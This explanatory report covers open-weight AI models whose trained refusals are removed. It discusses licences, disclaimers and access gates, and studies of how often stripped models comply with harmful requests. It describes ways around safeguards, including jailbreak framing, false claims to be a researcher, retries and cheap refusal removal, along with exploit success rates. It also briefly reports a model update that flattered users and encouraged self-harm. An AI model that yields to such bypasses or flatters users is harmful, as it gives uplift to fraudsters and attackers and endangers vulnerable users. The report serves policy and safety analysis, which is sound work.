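# Models released with their refusals removed: what disclaimers achieve and which safeguards remain

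## What does it mean to remove the refusals from a released model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone with enough computing power can run, change and copy it. Most developers train these models to refuse requests that the developers class as harmful, such as requests for help building a bomb. In refusal removal, other people alter the published parameters so that the model stops refusing. Many of them post the resulting stripped model online, though the people who make and download such models more often call them "uncensored" or "abliterated". A stripped model often comes with a disclaimer, which may be a warning, a statement that the model is for research only, or a line disowning the publisher's responsibility for what users do.

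### Weights, and who holds them

A language model is a large network of simple computing units. The strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight or, more or less interchangeably, a parameter. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how, during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly when the model makes a mistake on an example, and does this over an immense number of examples. What the model learns is stored in the weights, not in rules that someone wrote. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 report by the American public broadcaster NPR, compares the weights to the knobs and dials of a machine.

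The weights are a file, and not always an enormous one. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. The larger has about 117 billion parameters and takes up 60.8 GiB (about 65 gigabytes), according to its model card, the page that describes a model's origin, intended use and limits (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

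The weights of a closed model never leave computers under the developer's control. Users type into a website or an app, or their own software sends requests through a programming interface (an API), and they receive only the answers. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on chosen examples, without handing over the weights. A few developers publish their training data and code as well as the weights. Bengio and colleagues note that most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because the data and the training code stay private.

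For refusals, the step that matters is making the weights downloadable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close it again. Critics of openness often make this point, but one of the two organisations behind the framework is Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models itself.

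### How a model comes to refuse

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests during post-training, a late stage of its training. They first pre-train the model on a vast body of text, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips, or more, and produces a "base model". Post-training then turns the base model into one that behaves like an assistant. Developers train it on examples of the answers they want, reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those they dislike. OpenAI, for example, used post-training to teach its gpt-oss models to refuse a wide range of content, including illicit advice.

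Models tend to refuse harmful requests, but unevenly. NPR reports that some still get through, while users complain that models turn down innocent ones. Refusals can also be easy to overcome. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the hacking skills of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past its refusals by trying again a few times.

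### Knowledge, ability and willingness

How much help a model gives with a harmful request depends on what it knows, what it can do and what it is willing to do. Arguments about stripped models often run these together. ("Willing" is shorthand for how a model tends to respond, and implies nothing about wishes or intentions.)

A model's knowledge is the information in its weights. Models acquire most of it during pre-training, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that it is hard to remove afterwards. A developer who wants a model not to know something therefore has to act early. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss by filtering hazardous biosecurity material out of the pre-training data, which is quite different from training the finished model to refuse questions about biology.

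Ability is what a model can carry through. A model may know a lot about computer networks and still lose its way in the middle of a long attack. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due to become public. One test was a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Such results don't fully show what a model lacks. In its own tests on the same network, UK AISI could not tell whether a model stalled because one step was too hard or because it could not keep a long plan going.

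The Kimi K3 assessment also shows why testers distinguish a model's willingness to attack from its ability. They ran the American closed models with the surrounding safeguards switched off, since refusals would otherwise have hidden what the models could do. The publicly sold versions keep those safeguards on. Kimi K3 was a weaker attacker than the American models, but its own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations.

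Refusal training mostly affects a model's willingness to comply. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusal can be separated from most of a model's other abilities, as *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, recounts. Removing refusal has since become cheap. *Minionese* also reports a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that recognising a harmful request and refusing it are separate mechanisms inside a model. When a trick prompt suppresses the refusal, the model may still recognise the request as harmful. That work concerned prompts, not altered weights, so it does not prove that models with their refusals removed can still recognise harmful requests, but it does make it unsafe to assume that they can't.

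If removing refusals changes a model's willingness to answer and little else, it won't make a model that is bad at chemistry good at it. The user gets the original model's abilities without its refusals. How much harm this could enable depends on the model's knowledge and skill, and open-weight models keep improving in both. UK AISI found in mid-2026 that the leading open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

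A published refusal rate therefore describes only the version the developer released. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, calls this the key flaw in earlier safety testing of open-weight models. The researchers instead fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm before its release to see what an attacker could get it to do. OpenAI concluded that even the altered model stayed below its "High" threshold for biological, chemical and cyber risk. OpenAI set that threshold itself, and the result applies only to one model from August 2025. Still, the test addresses what matters for a release, which is what the model could do for someone who had removed its refusals. Fine-tuning of this kind goes further than removing refusals, because it can also add harmful skills that the original model lacked.

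### What a developer gives up at release

The developer of a closed model uses other controls as well as refusals. Once the weights are released, the options of detecting and disrupting misuse, improving safeguards as weaknesses emerge, controlling who has access and withdrawing the model are "lost permanently", according to UK AISI's 2026 account. The summary below adds some detail from Casper and colleagues and from Tse and colleagues.

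| Control | Closed model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | The developer can ask who customers are, grant access selectively and ban abusers | Lost. A downloaded copy needs no account |
| Request filters | Separate software blocks harmful requests and answers | The developer can supply filters with the model, but users can switch them off |
| Monitoring | The developer can look for patterns of abuse and trace them to a user | Lost. A private copy reports nothing back |
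| Updates | One fix reaches every user | The developer can publish a better version, but nobody has to adopt it |
| Withdrawal | The developer can roll the model back or shut it down | The developer can end its own downloads, but existing copies keep working |
| Refusal training | Users cannot reach the weights to undo it | Still in the file, and often easy to reverse |

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a large site that hosts model files. OpenAI knew this when it released the model. In its model card, it warned that determined attackers could train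 the refusals away after release, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

"Lost permanently" needs a qualification, which UK AISI gives elsewhere in the same account when it says that monitoring, filters and bans cannot be *universally* applied to an open-weight model. An inference provider, a company that runs models on its own machines and sells access, can still check and monitor its own customers, just as OpenAI can. But no single company controls all access to the model, so a person who dislikes one provider's rules can look for a laxer one or run the model at home. Tse and colleagues think, however, that the largest models still demand enough computing power and expertise to confine this risk mainly to well-resourced actors.

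Much of what users want from open weights depends on the developer giving up control. UK AISI lists the benefits as private hosting with no data going back to the developer, adaptation to particular tasks, and a dependable base that the provider cannot change or retire. Private hosting lets a hospital keep patient records on its own machines, where nobody outside can read its requests, but it hides a fraudster's requests in the same way. Once the weights are public, I see no way to give the hospital this privacy without also giving it to the fraudster.

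### Base models, jailbreaks and weak refusals

A stripped model behaves differently from a base model, though the two are easy to confuse because neither has working refusals. A base model has been trained only to continue text, not to be an assistant, so it may answer a question with a string of further questions, and getting steady help from it takes some skill. A stripped model has been through all of post-training and has lost only its refusals, so it still follows instructions, holds a conversation and has an eager manner. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at a counterterrorism research consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR it was jarring to watch some stripped models respond to a plan for a bomb with a "bubbly persona". He worried less about the information than about the encouragement, particularly for somebody with no other company.

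A stripped model also differs from a closed model that a user has jailbroken. A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that the model answers something it would normally refuse, for instance by posing the request as a poem. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions jailbreaks and fine-tuning together as ways around a model's safeguards, and the difference may matter little to the person who gets the answer, but it matters a lot to everyone else. A jailbreak does not change the weights, and the request still passes through the developer's filters. The developer may notice it and can then fix the problem for all users. According to Bengio and colleagues, many leading models now resist most known jailbreaks, though people keep finding new ones. Removing refusals changes the model file itself, so it only has to be done once. Tse and colleagues observe that a single altered copy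 can reach a large number of users, none of whom needs any skill at jailbreaking.

Some open-weight models rarely refuse requests even though nobody has removed their refusals. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on ordinary data can accidentally weaken refusals, and some developers build in few refusals to begin with. UK AISI's safety testers found that the recent open-weight models they examined were "largely unimpeded by safeguards" on hacking tasks. This matters for assigning blame, because removing refusals adds little harm when the original model would have complied anyway.

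A developer's accounts, filters and monitoring don't come with a model's released weights, but written terms and warnings can. OpenAI attached a licence and a usage policy to gpt-oss, and people who publish models with their refusals removed attach their own warnings and research-only statements. Do these terms and warnings reduce misuse, and what still protects people once the refusals are gone?

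## What do disclaimers, licences and access gates say?

A publisher can attach a warning, a licence or an access gate to a model, or combine all three in one release. A warning requires nothing of the user beyond reading it. A licence sets conditions on permission to use or copy the model. An access gate withholds the files until the visitor has done something, which may be as little as clicking a button. The phrase "for research only" may be either a remark on a web page or a term of a licence.

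### What each instrument asks

The warning on a model card is the mildest of these measures, since nobody has to agree to anything before using the model. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) notes that model cards have no explicit enforcement mechanism. A warning becomes a condition of use only if someone writes it into a licence. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States. According to its documentation, the model forecasts poorly elsewhere, and the paper's sample licence clause forbids users to forecast the weather outside that region.

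Other disclaimers divide responsibility between the publisher and the user. Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover its older Gemma open-weight models, users take the models "as is", assume the risks and are responsible for whatever the models produce. Ordinary software licences contain similar disclaimers. Such disclaimers don't require the user to behave differently, and a third person whom the user harms never agreed to them.

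A research-only statement limits what a model may be used for. The *GLM-130B License*, for an earlier model from Z.AI, permits use "solely for your non-commercial research purposes". If a publisher writes "research only" on a model card but attaches a licence that allows every use, the licence contradicts the request, which may or may not have legal force. Even in a licence, the condition sorts users by their purpose and whether their use is commercial, which are poor guides to danger. It may exclude a company that wants to test its own defences, while someone who asks for malware out of curiosity can call that research.

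A behavioural-use licence lets anyone use the model but forbids a list of harmful uses. McDuff and colleagues sorted 77 clauses from seven such licences into 22 kinds. Almost all the licences forbid discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and some also forbid medical advice or military use. None of the 22 kinds forbids removing a model's refusals. The OpenRAIL family of licences lets people modify and share a model freely if they pass the list on. On the face of those terms, somebody could remove a model's refusals and publish it with the list attached without breaching the licence, and a breach would occur later, when a user did something on the list.

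Another weakness of vague clauses is that most users can probably convince themselves that they comply. Contractor and colleagues make this point about the licence for JSON, a widely used data format, which included the sentence "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil."

Permissive licences have no such list and do not restrict harmful uses. The MIT licence lets anyone deal in the software "without restriction", a phrase that Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) keeps. Users mainly have to preserve the copyright notice. Apache 2.0, the other common permissive licence, also requires them to mark the files they have changed.

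An access gate sets conditions that people must meet before downloading a model. On Hugging Face, a publisher can require people to log in and accept conditions, but anyone with an account can do that. The publisher can also choose to approve each request by hand. *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration page that one user built, requires manual review of every request.

Hugging Face also lets publishers mark a page as "not for all audiences", which shows visitors a notice that they click past. The label warns of sensitive content, often sexual, and depends on publishers applying it honestly. It has little bearing on whether a model will help with fraud or weapons.

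### Four ways the words could work

Wording could reduce misuse by deterring users, by screening them, by creating legal liability, or by giving a platform grounds to remove a model.

Deterrence works on people who could break a rule but have something to lose. Contractor and colleagues argue that this describes large organisations, whose lawyers check a software licence before engineers adopt the software, and which will tend to enforce the restrictions on themselves to avoid an expensive lawsuit. This is plausible for a bank or a hospital, but it doesn't apply to an anonymous person who runs a model at home, with no legal department and little reason to expect discovery.

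Screening means checking who wants a model, and why, before they get it. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Because those models are closed, the companies can also monitor customers after admitting them. With open weights, screening applies only to people who download from the gated page. Once an approved user uploads a copy elsewhere, others can get the model without being screened.

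Liability depends on the licensor, the person or company that grants the licence, who could sue for breach of contract or infringement of intellectual property on discovering a violation. Contractor and colleagues advise licensors to work out in advance how they would detect a violation, what the consequences would be and how they would enforce them. They note that unlicensed use of an online photo is much easier to spot than unlicensed use of spelling-correction software, and a language model on a private machine is more like the spelling software.

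Their sample licence gives the licensor strong remedies on paper. The licensor may end the permission, demand every copy back, publicise the violation for a year and disable the software through built-in instructions. An ordinary file of weights contains no such instructions. "Licenses are only useful if they are enforced," they write, and they concede that an independent developer would struggle against a large corporation. They suggest that developers keep a public list of violations and seek free legal help together. Even then, the licence would give the licensor a claim, but a victim of the misuse would need some other legal ground.

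A hosting platform can take down a page without going to court, so removal is quicker than a lawsuit. Stated terms give the platform a rule to apply. If a licence requires people to pass on its restrictions and a page leaves them out, a moderator can see the problem without knowing what any user has done. Someone still has to find or report such pages, and removing them doesn't affect copies already downloaded. A disclaimer could also make removal less likely, if a moderator takes "research only" as a reason to leave a model up.

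| Instrument | Which of the four it could serve | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Model-card warning | Deterrence | Readers who are undecided, or who fear some consequence |
| Research-only statement | Deterrence; liability if it is a licence term | A definition of research, and someone who checks users' purposes |
| Behavioural-use licence | Deterrence, liability, grounds for removal | A licensor who watches for breaches and acts on them, and terms that stay with every copy |
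| Access gate | Screening; liability if it records who accepted the terms | Identity checks, human review, and no ungated copy elsewhere |
| Adult-content label | Screening of minors; grounds for removing unlabelled pages | Age checks, and moderators who look for missing labels |
| Permissive licence | None, as far as harmful use goes | The platform's own rules or the law would have to do the work |

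### The spread of behavioural-use licences

McDuff and colleagues date the proposal for behavioural-use licences to 2018. The licences were meant for developers who wanted to share their work but worried about misuse. The usual open-source licences gave these developers no control over use, and the alternative was to withhold the model. In 2019, OpenAI at first released only a much smaller version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. Contractor and colleagues presented licensing as less extreme than withholding a model.

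Few people used these licences until 2022, when two prominent models, the multilingual language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion, were released under them. Meta's Llama 2 followed in 2023 with its own licence and list of prohibited uses. McDuff and colleagues counted the model pages on Hugging Face under Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), the main group of behavioural-use licences. They found 209 in September 2022, 4,035 in January 2023 and 41,700 in January 2024. Over that period, RAIL's share of the pages that stated a licence rose from 1% to 24%. Llama 2's licence covered another 3,566 pages.

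The 41,700 pages do not each reflect a separate decision about misuse, because the licences require derivatives to carry the restrictions. McDuff and colleagues attribute the growth to a few well-known projects and the models derived from them. Text-to-image models were the most common type under a behavioural-use licence, which the researchers put down to Stable Diffusion. RAIL ranked second by number of pages but fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

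The team also interviewed four developers who had chosen such licences. A common theme was that they wanted to release their work openly but worried about how people would use it. One admitted that licensing was "not our expertise". The interviews explain why developers adopted the licences but don't measure whether users obeyed them.

### Back towards permissive terms

Stable Diffusion's first licence allowed commercial use but prohibited a list of harmful uses. In June 2024 Stability AI, the company behind the later versions, released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium under a non-commercial licence. Users complained, mainly about the limits on commercial use, and in July the company changed the terms so that businesses with annual revenue under $1 million could use the model for free.

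The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model under a custom licence with a list of prohibited uses, but chose the plain MIT licence for R1, its reasoning model, in January 2025. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, credit that choice with leading many developers, especially Chinese ones, to adopt MIT or Apache 2.0 during 2025. They report that in 2026 Google and Meta switched to Apache 2.0, while the leading Chinese developers moved to more restrictive licences.

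Most of the new restrictions protect revenue. Willison (2026), a programmer who collects unusual model licences on a blog, quotes several. Moonshot AI required products above a certain size to display the name of its Kimi K2 model. For Kimi K3, it requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to models and take in more than $20 million a year. The French company Mistral withheld its Devstral 2 model from any business with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. A small fraud operation would fall below all these thresholds. The licence of MiniMax M3, a Chinese model, is an exception. Brand and Lambert note that it prohibits certain uses as well as setting a revenue threshold.

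### The licence of GLM-5.3

Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August 2026. Its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), reports that the model's hacking ability developed faster than the company expected, and that the model more than doubled its predecessor's results on tests of exploiting software flaws. The card covers test results and how to run the model, but has no section on intended use or misuse. Hugging Face's record for *GLM 5.3* shows no access gate.

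noze's *GLM-5.3*, a reading of the licence by an Italian technology company, describes a text that follows MIT almost word for word, including rights to modify the model and publish derivatives. It has one added condition. A company that sells access to models, and whose revenue together with its affiliates' exceeds $10 billion over twelve months, must pass a "security review" by Z.AI before any commercial use. Z.AI decides what the review covers. The condition exempts products that merely have the model built in, and services that pass requests to a model hosted by someone else.

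Brand and Lambert treat this licence as part of the Chinese turn towards restriction and object that it doesn't define "affiliates", which leaves companies unsure whether it applies to them. But noze concludes that it works like MIT for nearly everyone. The model names are also easy to confuse, because the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash came out under plain MIT, as did GLM-5.2, according to Willison.

noze's reading of the licence is more useful for assessing misuse. The licence doesn't list harmful uses or prohibit removing refusals. A security review could in principle make a host monitor its customers, but Z.AI reviews only the largest companies, and a user looking for a host with lax rules would more likely find a small one.

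### Gemma and the ban on circumventing safety filters

Google took the opposite approach with its first Gemma models. Its *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids a long list of uses, from phishing to promoting violence. It also forbids attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters" or to "intentionally drive" a Gemma model to act against the policy. The general terms also bar users from encouraging or permitting anyone else to break those terms.

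Google probably meant its Gemma policy to forbid removing refusals, but the wording leaves room for argument. The policy doesn't define "safety filter", which often means separate screening software rather than a model's trained refusals. The general terms also allow people to modify Gemma and publish the result if they meet certain conditions. Removing a Gemma model's refusals and using it to write phishing emails plainly breaks the policy. The case against someone who only publishes the modified model is weaker, though the ban on encouraging violations supports it.

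In the same terms, Google reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". In practice it can do that only on its own services. Under its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, automated systems and human reviewers check those services for misuse, including attempts to get around safety protections.

The policy does not apply to Google's newest open-weight models. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 on 2 April 2026, and its *Gemma 4* (2026) presents freedom from "prescriptive terms of service" as a benefit to developers. In a separate launch post, Google attributed the change to developers' feedback. The terms for Google's most capable open models therefore do not ban circumventing safeguards, though those for its older models still do.

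Google still restricts the use of some models, including its health models, which have a separate policy, the *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*. The rules for Gemma 4 depend on how a person accesses it. Dawid_M asked on Google's developer forum, in *GEMMA API. Important question*, about using the model through Google's API. The reply was that the Prohibited Use Policy applied because the user had not downloaded the weights.

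### What happens when someone republishes a derivative

A person who uploads an altered model chooses which licence its page displays, but may not have the right to license the model on those terms. As Contractor and colleagues explain, licensors can grant only the permissions they have the power to give. If somebody removes the refusals from a Gemma 3 model and labels the result "MIT", the label cannot release the next user from Google's restrictions.

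Google's terms require the republisher to include the use restrictions in the new terms as an enforceable provision, notify recipients of them and provide a copy of Google's own terms. The republisher must also put a prominent notice on any files it has changed. It may add other terms only if they don't conflict with Google's, and permission to use the model "without restriction" clearly does. If the republisher breaches the agreement, Google can end it, and the republisher must then delete every copy and stop distributing the model.

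Google applies these duties to Gemma "regardless of the source that you obtained it from". It even counts a new model as a derivative if someone trained it on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly. Some publishers comply, such as the publisher of a repackaged Gemma 2 on Hugging Face that reproduces Google's terms. But if a publisher drops the terms, the next user sees only the MIT label and may build on the model and pass the label on in good faith. On paper, the restrictions still apply to that user, who can't learn of them from the page.

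McDuff and colleagues propose software that would scan a project's components and list the licence conditions that apply to it. They think a model that combines parts under different responsible AI licences would most likely have to meet the stricter set of conditions. The scan could help honest developers who have lost track of these conditions, but it would be less useful against a publisher who conceals what the model came from.

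If the original model has a permissive licence, the republisher can add restrictions. Contractor and colleagues note that Apache 2.0 lets people release derivatives under new clauses, whereas version 3 of the GPL, an open-source licence that requires people to pass on the same freedoms, does not. Someone who removes Gemma 4's refusals can therefore limit their version to research use, even though Google doesn't require it. Those terms cover only that version, and the original remains available under Apache 2.0, so anyone else can remove its refusals and publish the result with no restrictions on use.

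## What will a model do once its refusals are gone?

Most models with their refusals removed carry out most of the harmful requests that testers give them. Researchers have done less to measure how often the results work.

### How often stripped models comply

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) compared 20 models stripped of their refusals with five that still had them. A script chose the stripped models from 8,608 pages on Hugging Face, favouring large and recent ones from each model family, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. All of them could run on high-end consumer hardware, so the sample leaves out the largest open-weight models.

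Each model received the same 50 prompts, which asked for things like phishing scripts, election disinformation and ways round regulations. DeepSeek R1 wrote the first drafts and Sokhansanj revised them by hand. Sokhansanj avoided the standard public test sets because people may have used those same prompts to remove the models' refusals. All but three prompts were plain requests with no jailbreak attempt.

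OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the answers. As a check, Sokhansanj graded 300 of them by hand and agreed with GPT-5 99.7% of the time about whether the model had complied. Partial help counted as compliance, but errors and gibberish did not.

The stripped models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. Compliance did not depend on size: a stripped model with about 14 billion parameters ranked sixth for compliance, ahead of many larger ones, and a version compressed to save memory ranked second. This makes sense if removing refusals mostly changes whether a model complies, since a small model can comply with every prompt even if it has little knowledge to draw on.

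The 80% is an average over very different kinds of requests. Compliance with harmful instructions, which include requests for phishing scripts, rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. It rose least for prompts that invited stereotyping. Even unmodified models often answered prompts about matters that Chinese law regulates, such as social stability. The figure for harmful instructions is therefore a better guide than the average to how a stripped model responds to a request for help with fraud.

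Sokhansanj also did not test each stripped model against its own original, so the gap of about 61 points partly reflects differences between model families. One of the five unmodified models complied with 39% of the prompts, which raised the group's average; the other four averaged about 14%.

Stripped models also still decline some requests. Those in the study failed to comply about 17% of the time, excluding errors and gibberish. Publishers' own figures vary too, and *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mentions a stripped version of GLM-5.3 whose publisher claims it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. The word "uncensored" on a model's page describes the publisher's aim, which the model may not fully achieve.

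### The terrorism benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, recorded higher compliance rates in a pilot benchmark in July 2026. The two stripped models in the benchmark complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Third parties had built both from open-weight models and put them on public download sites. Two models are too few for a reliable average. The prompts also covered a narrower range than Sokhansanj's. They all concerned terrorism or violent extremism, and none tested stereotyping, where removing refusals has the least effect.

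The pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Its designers had listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them. The testers sent one message per test, without jailbreaks, follow-up questions or retries after a refusal, so a persistent user could probably get more out of the same models.

Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals. Another 15% were what the organisation calls hedged compliance, in which the model opens with a refusal and then supplies the content. A grader who looked only at how each answer began would put the refusal rate at 72%. This makes refusal rates from different studies hard to compare, and a low compliance rate may only mean that the grader didn't read the full answers.

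Models that still had their refusals turned down about 80% of requests about explosives, but the models in the pilot complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. Removing refusals would make a large difference to requests about explosives and a smaller one to requests about the other three subjects, because the original models already help with most of those.

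### Calling it research

Tech Against Terrorism also varied the reason the user gave. Average compliance rose from 17% when the user openly wanted to cause harm to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher, although the technical content of the prompt stayed the same.

Twenty-five of the 27 models had their refusals intact, so this finding is mainly about ordinary models. It also matters for research-only statements, because even a model with working refusals can't check a user's purpose, and in this pilot an unsupported claim about that purpose was often enough to get it to comply.

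The result also means that removing refusals helps a user less if that user is willing to lie. A stripped model complies five or six times as often as models do for a user who admits to a harmful purpose (17%), but only a little more than twice as often as they do for a user who claims to be a researcher. These ratios are rough because they compare two particular stripped models with an average over the whole sample, and some models were much harder to sway. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest in the pilot.

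A real terrorism researcher is as likely to get help from the model as someone pretending to be one. If a 42% success rate is typical, more than half of honest requests fail.

### When the model complies and the answer is wrong

A model can agree to help and then give a useless answer. A grader who checks only whether the model complied will count confident but wrong instructions as a success for the attacker.

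Tech Against Terrorism tried to correct for this by grading uplift, the help a model gives beyond what a person could find without it. The testers compared each model's answer with what a competent person would have found through equivalent web searches in a similar time. About a third of responses gave real assistance beyond the search results. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, the testers also checked accuracy. Fifteen of the 27 models produced at least one answer in this area that went beyond public information, and nine produced content that was accurate and detailed enough to act on. Because a single such answer was enough for a model to be counted among the fifteen, that figure measures how widespread the problem is across models but not how often a user would encounter it.

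Hacking is easier to grade, because an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) either works or doesn't. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.AI, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. But its researchers also rate GLM-5.3 close to one of Anthropic's own best hacking models, a finding that doesn't favour Anthropic.

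One of the tests used ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability, did so in 56 (14%). On a set of 100 harder tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero.

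Stokel-Walker reports that, in separate tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its refusals. According to Vonk, removing them cost about $1,200.

### Multiplying the two

The share of harmful requests that end in something usable is roughly the compliance rate times the chance that an answer works once the model has complied:

usable output = compliance rate × chance that the answer works

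Suppose a model complies with 20% of harmful requests and 12% of its answers work. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, it attempts 200 and produces 24 usable answers. If somebody removes its refusals and its skill stays the same, it attempts all 1,000 and produces 120 usable answers. That is five times as many, but the model still fails on 88% of the requests.

| Illustrative case | Compliance rate | Chance that an answer works | Usable output |
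|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals intact | 20% | 12% | 2.4% |
| Refusals removed, skill unchanged | 100% | 12% | 12% |
| Refusals removed, success rate down by a quarter | 100% | 9% | 9% |
| Refusals removed, but the model never learned the subject | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Removing refusals can raise compliance to 100% at most. This can increase a model's output up to fivefold if it originally complied with 20% of requests, but adds nothing if it already complied with all of them. Removal would also have to damage the model severely to make it less useful to an attacker than the original. In the example, the success rate would have to fall from 12% to below 2.4%.

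The 12% in this example matches GLM-5.3's rate on ExploitBench, but the example doesn't describe GLM-5.3, because the 12% and the full compliance after removal come from different sets of tests. GLM-5.2 never refused similar exploit tasks in testing. If GLM-5.3 behaves like its predecessor, the 12% already reflects nearly full compliance, and removing its refusals would hardly raise it. The gain would come from requests the original refuses, such as those with an openly malicious purpose.

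The calculation assumes that the model is as good at the requests it used to refuse as at those it used to answer. This may be wrong, because developers train models hardest to refuse the most dangerous requests, which may also be the most difficult to carry out. If so, the true gain is less than fivefold. The formula also counts every usable answer equally, whether it is a phishing email or a way into a hospital's network.

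### What counts as a success

Even the measured chance that an answer works depends heavily on the scoring. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.AI scored GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench. Compared with Anthropic's 12%, that looks like a serious disagreement about how dangerous the model is.

The figures of 54.4% and 12% are probably compatible. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that ExploitBench awards 16 markers of progress, from reproducing a crash to executing any code the attacker likes. CAISI reports the share of all available markers that a model collects. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% by that measure, but succeeded in only 14% of attempts by Anthropic's count of complete exploits. Z.AI most likely used the markers as well, which would explain the gap between 54.4% and 12%. The count of complete exploits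 is the better figure for the multiplication above, because a half-built exploit is of little use to an attacker who can't finish it, though a skilled attacker might be able to.

Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt at a given flaw had an independent 12% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 72% of the time. But if the 410 attempts were ten at each of 41 flaws, the 50 successes could also come from a model that exploits five of the flaws every time and never the others, in which case retrying wouldn't help the attacker. The truth is presumably somewhere between the two, but the overall rate of 12% doesn't show where.

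Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, gave GLM-5.3 repeated attempts at 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed 3 of them at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which would make it less reliable for an attacker.

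A low success rate protects people less when an attacker can fail repeatedly without consequences. Someone who tests exploits against a browser on a private machine can discard the failures and loses only computing time. A failed attempt against a live network that people are monitoring may raise the alarm. A novice who asks for a chemical procedure may have no safe way to find out which answer is right. A 12% success rate is therefore more worrying for browser exploits than it would be for chemistry.

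The user's skill also matters. In June 2026, a researcher told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026) that much of the AI-made malware then in circulation was not very good, and that attackers' skill in using AI had not caught up with their ambitions. GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.AI published two months later, seems to need less help. According to Vonk, an Anthropic researcher set it to work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser and supervised it for less than an hour. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. But the researcher was an expert, and one success doesn't establish what a beginner could do with the model.

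### What removal costs in ability

Altering a model's weights could damage more than its refusals. In Sokhansanj's study, 0.6% of the stripped models' responses were errors and 2.6% were nonsense, such as endlessly repeated words. The unmodified models produced neither. These figures support the claim that stripped models nearly always produce coherent text. They don't establish Sokhansanj's broader conclusion that people can remove refusals without giving up capability, because the study did not measure whether the text was correct or how the models performed on harmless tasks.

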